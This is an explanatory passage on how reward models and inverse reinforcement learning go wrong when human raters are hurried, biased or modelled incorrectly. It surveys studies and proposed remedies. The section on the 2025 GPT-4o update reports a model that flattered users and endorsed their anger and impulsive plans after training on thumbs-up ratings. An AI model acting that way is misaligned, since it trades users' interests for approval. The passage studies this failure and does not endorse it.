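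In the worst case, a small error in a researcher's model of how someone behaves can lead to the wrong conclusion about what they want. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and likes low numbers, but has an odd weakness for numbers extremely close to 0.9. If that range is narrow enough, they behave almost exactly like someone without the weakness. But if the only recorded choice is 0.9, a researcher who doesn't know about the weakness will conclude that they like high numbers. Hong and colleagues proved that a misleading person of this kind is possible for any set of recorded choices, provided the actions are continuous. They think such people are unlikely in practice, because the weakness has to fall on exactly the choices that the researcher recorded.

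Their second result is more hopeful. It requires behaviour to respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further mustn't make vanilla attractive again. Under this condition,

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward}\le\frac{2}{c}\times\text{average error in the model of the person}$$

where $c$ measures how sharply the behaviour favours one reward over similar ones. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. If $c$ is very small, though, the limit may be too loose to be useful.

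Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and then on 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed skilled flying could put the pad in the wrong place. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers made the assumed pilot more like the human ones. This is encouraging, but the program had only one number to infer. The researchers also moved the assumed pilot directly towards a copy of the human behaviour, whereas someone improving a model of a person doesn't usually know which changes would make it more accurate.

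Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are tolerable. Assuming that people always choose the best action tolerates no mistakes at all. The noisy-choice model tolerates some:

| What the researcher gets wrong | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| How random the person's choices are | The ranking of all ways of behaving |
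| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is always the likeliest and every action sometimes occurs | The best way of behaving |
| How much the person values the future, or what their actions lead to | Nothing is guaranteed |

The hurried raters violate the condition in the second row because they choose the better answer only about 41% of the time when it is the shorter one.

In the third row, even a tiny mistake can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Suppose, in the maze with the blue room, that a person values the next moment at 0.90 of the present one, but the researcher assumes 0.91. The inferred reward might include 910 points for entering the room and a loss of 1,000 for leaving it a moment later. At 0.91 these cancel exactly, so the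 researcher has no reason to reject them. At 0.90 the loss counts for only 900, which leaves a bonus of 10 points for visiting the room. The two routes differed by just 1 point, so the bonus would decide which door to take.

This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who proved that a small mistake about short-sightedness has a limited effect. But they assumed that only one reward fits the data, which excludes the enormous cancelling terms. Skalse and Abate call that assumption unrealistic. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for turning left are very close but lead to opposite turns. Still, they accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the bad cases. For example, a researcher who knows that only landing on the pad matters is in a much better position than one who knows nothing about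 what the person wants.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

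OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. Training already combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It noted that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. A user may click thumbs-up because an answer was correct, or merely because it was pleasant to read.

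OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the positive results from users over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Its weakness was that it shared at least one of these measures with the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both. OpenAI promised to test for flattery directly and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good.

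This is the company's own early assessment, and it gives no figures for how much each change contributed. There is some other evidence that raters favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most evidence on whether preference training increases flattery is observational, and often doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of the method used to maximise it.

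### More time on the site

Usage is also an imperfect measure of what people want, because people sometimes keep doing things they would rather stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

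In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, such as a video, the reflective side still wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may keep the user watching anyway, with probability $p$ after each item. If each wanted item is worth $v$ and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere, then

$$\text{items watched}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{net benefit}=\frac{v-1}{1-q}-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

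on average. The user knows the expected benefit and stays away if it is negative. With $v=2$, the results are:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Almost impossible to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

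A platform that sees users watch 10 items instead of 5 can't tell whether it has doubled their benefit or eliminated it. If the platform can only make its content harder to stop watching, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves users with no benefit. Making it any harder to stop causes them to quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues reach these results for a platform that is trying to help its users, so the results don't depend on a desire for advertising revenue.

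Their model is theoretical, and they treat the reflective side as the person's real preferences. That is reasonable for crisps, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour. Someone might enjoy a whole evening of videos and then regret it out of guilt. A platform could learn more by inserting a pause after each item or asking users the next day whether the time was well spent, but neither would settle which side of the person should count.

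### Reasons and altered examples

One remedy is to ask people to explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box big enough for some toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model could fit these choices perfectly by assigning reward to redness, and would then rank a small red box above a large blue one.

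Their method adds a short reason to the choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the same mathematical space that represents the robot's movements. The method then splits the reward into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to account for the choice. In simulated robot tasks, this made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when features such as colour were no longer correlated with the right choice. On new tasks, robots trained with the learned rewards performed up to twice as well.

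Those are the best cases, and the method depends on raters' stated reasons being accurate. A hurried rater who picked the longer answer probably won't write "because it was longer". They may write that it was more thorough, and believe it, in which case the reason would reinforce the mistake.

An experimenter can change the examples instead of relying on what people say about themselves. Showing a small red box next to a large blue one would reveal which feature matters. For written answers, *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model edit an answer to remove one feature while changing unrelated content as little as possible. An experimenter could shorten an answer this way and give unhurried people both versions. But it's hard to shorten an answer much without losing something useful, so some preference for the longer version might be justified.

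*Patterning in Practice* (2026) keeps the original examples but changes how much each one counts, so that the retrained system relies less on superficial cues. This requires some examples in which following the cue would not lead to the better answer. If every large box in the data is red, no choice of weights can separate size from colour. The experiments with moved coins suggest that even a few such examples can help a lot.

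### Allowing for raters' mistakes

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to give less weight to choices that look like mistakes. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number $\beta$, which is near 1 for a trustworthy choice and near 0 for a doubtful one. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and

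$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ is how sharply it falls. With $\theta=0.5$ and $k=10$, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

The researchers used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, one with 205 questions and the other with 30,000. In a well-known example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more likely than the second. The researchers simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer, by default three times out of four. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

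This shows that the method can work when most of the ratings are wrong, as long as the errors can be identified some other way. The questions had right answers, or at least answers that were clearly less biased. Even so, the language model sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct it. It is much harder to label a preference for long answers as a mistake or a matter of taste. A judge that confidently rated long answers lower would replace the raters' preference with its own.

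Researchers can also look for signs of haste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and recommends checking unusually fast ratings and avoiding pay schemes that penalise careful thought. It also warns that a forced choice can hide a rater's lack of preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) combines choices with response times, using the diffusion model of decisions. If that model's assumptions hold, this method recovers the average preference of a mixed group even when nobody knows which rater made which choice. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, although they would be easy to record.

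### Staying uncertain about the objective

A system can also allow for errors in its reward model. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining them with other kinds of data, and considering training methods that don't assume the reward is correct.

Suppose a system estimates that a long answer is equally likely to be worth 1 point more or 1 point less to a user than a short one. Without more information, neither length is better on average. If the system first asks whether the user wants a full answer, it gains an average of half a point over always giving a short one, so the question is worth asking if it bothers the user by less than that. A system that used a single fixed estimate of the reward for length would calculate no benefit from asking.

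Hong and colleagues note that methods that keep a range of possible rewards are harder to use on large problems than those that find a single best fit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats an answer's score as a random quantity instead of a fixed number, with the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case. A spread of scores can represent disagreement among raters or doubt about an answer's quality, but it doesn't by itself represent doubt about whether the raters were hurried.

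A system can infer the right objective only if the explanations it considers include the correct one. Suppose that in 10,000 comparisons between equally good answers, people chose the longer answer 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts the value of the extra length between about 0.95 and 1.04, with 95% confidence. If the raters were hurried and length is worth nothing to them, the system has become almost certain of something false. To avoid this, its designers would have to include haste among the possible explanations from the start and collect some ratings from people who had plenty of time.
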